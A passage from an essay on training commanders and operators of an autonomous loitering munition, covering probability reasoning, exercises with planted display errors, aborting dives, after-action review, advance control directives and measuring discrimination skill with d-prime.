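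In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt lists the special skills of a commander of autonomous systems, including knowing what makes the system stop, understanding the confidence figures it reports, and reasoning about probabilities and hypothetical situations. In one of her examples, a sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead, but there may be no truck if the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool the sensor.

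An instructor could give officers the munition's test report and ask what it implies for tomorrow's mission. Suppose they plan ten searches, each likely to meet 30 large civilian vehicles and no tank. At one mistake per 2,000 vehicles, the chance of at least one dive on a civilian vehicle is about 14 per cent. The munition has been tested too little in snow to rule out a rate of one in 40 there, and at that rate about five of the ten searches would end in such a dive if it snowed. An officer who has worked this out is less likely to treat "one in 2,000" as meaning "never".

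Devitt cites research in which training people to handle uncertain information without time pressure helped them decide faster under pressure. That is a good reason to teach the arithmetic before the exercises begin. Commanders should also have to requalify when engineers change the software in a way that affects its limits, since what the commanders learned may no longer be true.

### Practice in saying no

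Service members need to recognise when it may be wrong to delegate a decision to a machine, as Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times. Officers can practise this with pairs of missions that differ in a single fact.

| Mission | Changed fact | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| A scout saw four tanks and no civilians in a valley 20 minutes ago | The report is nine hours old | The commander waits for a new report |
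| The harvest ended last week | Two farms are still harvesting | The commander uses another weapon or none |
| The operator has been on duty for three hours | The operator has been on duty for nine | Another operator takes over before launch |
| A tank is retreating past an occupied farmhouse | The tank is shelling a town | Officers have to argue it out |

The last pair has no agreed answer. Thompson and Jetly report a proposal to include such cases in training so that officers learn to act when every option does some harm. Instructors can still grade officers' reasoning, including whether they asked who was in the farmhouse.

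The exercises should include plenty of missions in which launching is right. Otherwise officers will learn that refusing always earns a good mark, and the British results suggest that some may already be inclined to refuse. In a war, an unnecessary refusal could harm the soldiers whom the munition was meant to protect.

Refusing is also harder when a superior wants a launch. An instructor can play an impatient brigade commander who says that the neighbouring battalion has already fired three weapons. Thompson and Jetly want training to cover pressure from peers and leaders, and the bullying that can follow when a soldier raises a moral objection.

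### Planted errors and real time pressure

In the next stage, instructors plant errors in the munition's display. It might label a bus as armoured, miss a column of cars or show a road as it looked ten minutes earlier. Devitt suggests slowing fast systems down in simulation first, so that people can work through each decision. The officers can then repeat the exercise at full speed.

She describes an add-on to a military wargame that already does some of this. It makes simulated sensors inaccurate and delays or corrupts messages, so subordinates carry out orders their commander did not intend. Its developers had not yet validated it, but the munition's trainers could use the same idea to show commanders a search area 400 metres from the one they had marked.

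The number of planted errors should vary between sessions. If every session contains three, trainees will stop looking once they have found three. Some sessions should contain no errors, and some errors should be of kinds the instructors have never mentioned, because a trainee who has memorised a list of faults may miss anything that isn't on it.

Some sessions should also come at the end of a long shift. Thompson and Jetly cite studies in which people who had lost sleep were worse at recognising that a problem had a moral side. They suggest that breathing exercises and mental rehearsal, which Canadian forces teach for coping with stress, might also help people make moral decisions, though they say nobody has yet confirmed this.

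It is reasonable to expect this stage to work, because experiments on delegation have found that people often accept wrong advice from machines, and John Hawley thought that Patriot crews needed more practice with ambiguous situations. But an army that trains officers with planted errors would have to test for itself whether those officers do better, and whether the improvement lasts six months.

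### Practice in aborting

An operator who sees that a dive is wrong must also stop it in time. If the operator has to call the commander for permission, and the call takes 12 of the 20 seconds of video, the operator has at most eight seconds left to look at the vehicle. One afternoon of practice would probably persuade the unit to let operators stop a dive without asking first.

Trainees should practise stopping a whole search as well as a single dive. A commander might learn, 15 minutes after launch, that refugees in cars have turned onto a road two kilometres outside the marked area. The screen shows no problem yet, and the munition may be about to find the tanks. The commander has to estimate when the cars will arrive and set a time to end the search.

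Trainees also need to experience an abort that fails. In some training runs, the radio link should drop just after the operator presses the abort button, so that the crew learns what the munition does next and whom to warn. An operator who has only seen the button work may rely on it too much and let a search continue despite doubts about it.

Commanders can easily undo this training. If an operator stops a weapon's dive on what turns out to be a real tank, and the commander complains in front of the crew, the next operator will hesitate to stop one. The commander can ask what the operator saw without treating the missed target as an offence.

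### Reviewing who decided what

Suppose the munition dives on a dummy bus during an exercise. The operator says that the commander chose the area. The commander says that a staff officer had reported the road closed. The staff officer had copied that from a message sent the night before, which gave no time for the closure. All three made decisions that contributed to the bus being hit, and in the confusion of a real strike they might never have discovered how those decisions combined.

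Everyone should write down what they believed at launch before they see the recording, because people who already know that the vehicle was a bus tend to remember having had doubts. The instructor can then play back the munition's log alongside the radio traffic and ask who made each decision, what that person knew and who could have told them more. In this case, the unit might decide that every road report must include a time.

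The review after an exercise should judge decisions by what people knew when they made them, because whether a weapon hits a tank or a bus depends on luck as well as care. Instructors can run the same mission twice with different luck. If officers praise the commander in one run and condemn the same choices in the other, they can discuss why the outcome changed their judgment.

Unit leaders should lead the discussion. Warner and colleagues thought the film clips shown in Iraq mattered less than hearing leaders say what they expected. Thompson and Jetly think such training will fail if leaders and instructors do not seem to believe in it.

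### Advance control directives

Commanders can also do some of their hardest thinking before a mission. Devitt points out that practice can speed up quick reactions but not slow, deliberate reasoning. She therefore proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander decides beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

The idea comes from advance care directives in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments doctors should give or withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. The decision remains the patient's even though other people carry it out months later. Devitt adds that people can feel responsible for delayed results, as a gardener does for a crop planted six months earlier.

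A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, after working with the system in simulations and trials. Devitt lists nine things it might contain. A directive for the loitering munition could look like the following example, whose details are invented.

| Part of the directive | Entry for one morning's mission |
|---|---|
| The system | One munition with software version 4.2, a camera and a heat sensor |
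| Conditions | Dry ground, clear air, no harvest, and a scout's report less than 30 minutes old |
| Mission | One 40-minute search of the marked twelve square kilometres for listed tanks and tracked carriers |
| Law and orders | The rules of engagement and the legal adviser's conditions, with no attacks on people |
| The commander's goals and risks | Keep armour from reaching the bridge, and let a doubtful vehicle go even if it may be a tank |
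| Responsibility | The commander answers for the area and the launch, the operator for stopping dives that are visibly wrong, and the project's named owners for the software and its tests |
| Safety | No new dive after three seconds without a link, and the operator may stop the munition without asking |
| A damaged or unexploded munition | Record where it came down, warn people nearby and send a disposal team |
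| Records | Images, scores, commands, software version and the time of the scout's last report |

The fifth entry is the most useful addition to the weapon's general approval. Officials can approve the munition for open country, but only the commander can judge how much holding the bridge matters this morning. Writing down that judgment also lets a superior object before the launch. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a higher commander should understand the directive for each system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

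Devitt acknowledges much evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that an autonomous system, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that engineers can limit what it does. This answers only part of the problem, because the farmland can still change. A commander writing a directive for the next 40 minutes has far less to foresee than a patient writing one for the last years of life, so the commander's directive should lapse if the launch is late or any of its conditions fails.

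The commander's legal duty to judge the attack continues after signing the directive. If the ICRC is right that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, the commander has to check at that moment that the directive still fits the facts. Units may also copy the previous day's directive and change only the date. Devitt expects armies to build up a library of directives, which would save work but make copying easier. An instructor could test for this by leaving an outdated road report in the template and seeing which commanders sign it.

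Devitt's directive is a proposal, and the legal requirements and limits for each weapon still have to be worked out. An army could test it by having half of its trainee commanders write a directive and the other half use the usual orders, then putting both groups through the same exercises.

### Telling skill from caution

A course can make people more cautious without making them better at recognising civilian vehicles. Trainers can distinguish greater caution from better recognition by using a decision-support version of the munition's software, which proposes targets for a person to approve. Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are armoured. It proposes 39 as targets, of which 19 are armoured and 20 are civilian.

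A trusting reviewer approves 95 per cent of the true proposals and 70 per cent of the false ones, and so approves 14 civilian vehicles as targets. A skilled reviewer approves 90 per cent of the true proposals and 20 per cent of the false ones, which reduces the number of civilian vehicles approved to four.

Psychologists measure the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart with a number called d′, or "d-prime":

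d′ = *z*(share of true proposals approved) − *z*(share of false proposals approved)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who approves true and false proposals at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

| Reviewer | Armoured vehicles approved, of 19 | Civilian vehicles approved, of 20 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (95% and 70%) | 18 | 14 | 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12 |
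| Skilled (90% and 20%) | 17 | 4 | 1.282 + 0.842 = 2.12 |
| Cautious (61% and 20%) | About 12 | 4 | 0.279 + 0.842 = 1.12 |

The cautious reviewer spares as many civilian vehicles as the skilled one but rejects about five more armoured ones. This reviewer can tell the vehicles apart no better than the trusting reviewer, and only demands stronger evidence before approving anything. A course that turns trusting reviewers into cautious ones may still save lives, but the army could get the same result by ordering everyone to be stricter. A rise in d′ shows that reviewers have learned to tell the vehicles apart better.

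One session of 39 proposals is too short to prove a rise. The difference of 1.00 between the trusting and skilled reviewers has a margin of error of about ±1.5, so it could easily be chance. Ten times as many proposals would reduce the margin to about ±0.5. The formula also assumes that a reviewer's impressions of the two kinds of vehicle follow bell curves of equal width, which is often only roughly true.

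To find out whether the course caused a rise, the army should randomly choose some officers to take it first and let the rest take it later. It should test both groups on the same new images, at the speed and in the mix expected in the field, and test them on another set several months afterwards. This would avoid the main weaknesses of the study in Iraq, because the test would have a comparison group and the trainers would observe what people did instead of asking them about it.

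A high d′ shows that a reviewer can tell targets from non-targets, but it does not prove good moral judgment. A reviewer who approves an attack on a tank gains a point for recognising the tank even if children are playing beside it. Trainers therefore need a separate score for refusing unlawful or disproportionate attacks and for deciding not to launch at all.

### What training cannot supply

Practice makes people quicker only up to a point. Even after a hundred sessions, an operator will not reliably recognise a bus in half a second. If buses and carriers look the same on the screen at dusk, everyone's d′ (their ability to tell the two apart) will be near zero, and a strict instructor will only teach people to reject both.

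Training also cannot give a crew information that never reaches it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

Treating a failure by many trainees as a test result for the weapon is one way to keep an army from using training to make up for a bad design. An army may be tempted to do this because a new lesson is cheaper than a new display. If 18 of 20 officers let the same planted error through, the chief interface designer should see the recordings before the instructors write another lesson. If the designer cannot fix the display, the approving official should remove that use from the weapon's operating envelope.

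### Moving the blame onto commanders

Critics could object that this training makes it easier to blame commanders. Once an officer has signed for a course on the software's faults, the manufacturer can point to the signature after a strike goes wrong. The officer then becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over. The officer may also have had no real chance to refuse the weapon, if the unit had no other way to stop the tanks.

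Pyle would hold commanders responsible for what their machines do. One benefit she expects is that commanders will limit a machine's freedom and avoid using it where the outcome is uncertain. Commanders already have a duty to set rules for their subordinates, train them, watch them and punish misconduct, but Pyle admits it is unclear how they could do the same for machines.

A well-designed course can also protect commanders from unfair blame, because it shows what the army told them and what it left out. Devitt argues that a commander who receives partial information, chosen to suit someone's agenda, cannot decide freely enough to be morally responsible for the result. She uses the term "cooked apples" for soldiers who lose their awareness and freedom to act inside a complicated system, and argues that it is wrong to treat them like "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules.

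That reply works only if trained commanders have the power to act on what they know. They have to be able to refuse a launch without damaging their careers, and to report a fault to someone with the budget to repair it. The critics are right if the army teaches officers to recognise a bad mission and then punishes those who decline it.

### What armed forces teach now

Official documents outline current training but give little detail about what commanders practise. According to Devitt, Australia told other states in 2019 that its controls on autonomous weapons include legal and proficiency training while a weapon is being tested and accepted, followed by more training and certification before forces deploy with it. She would also involve commanders during development, so that they can try the controls and help set the weapon's limits.

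*Ethical Education in the German Armed Forces* (2019) reported that Germany's defence ministry was about to issue a regulation setting common standards for teaching ethics, which would cover everyone in the armed forces and the ministry's civilian and military executives. That would give officers a general foundation, but the munition's commanders would still need to learn about snow, harvesters and lost radio links.

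In the United States, the armed services must already certify their operators' training, and the AI curriculum that the president ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 October. But the Pentagon may not have enough people to teach this material. KJZZ reports that the central office for responsible AI, which helps manage education on the department's guidelines, is understaffed. Officials on AI projects said that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. Daniels told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to teach the whole force about AI.

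The department has also been slow to identify its AI workers. In August 2024 it planned to label their jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and as of September 2025 it had not updated GAO. A commander who launches the munition may not count as an AI worker, so even a complete list could miss some of the people who most need the course.

An army could publish the number of failures on its course for trainee commanders without showing an enemy how to fool the weapon. If nobody ever fails, Parliament or Congress should ask to see the exercises.
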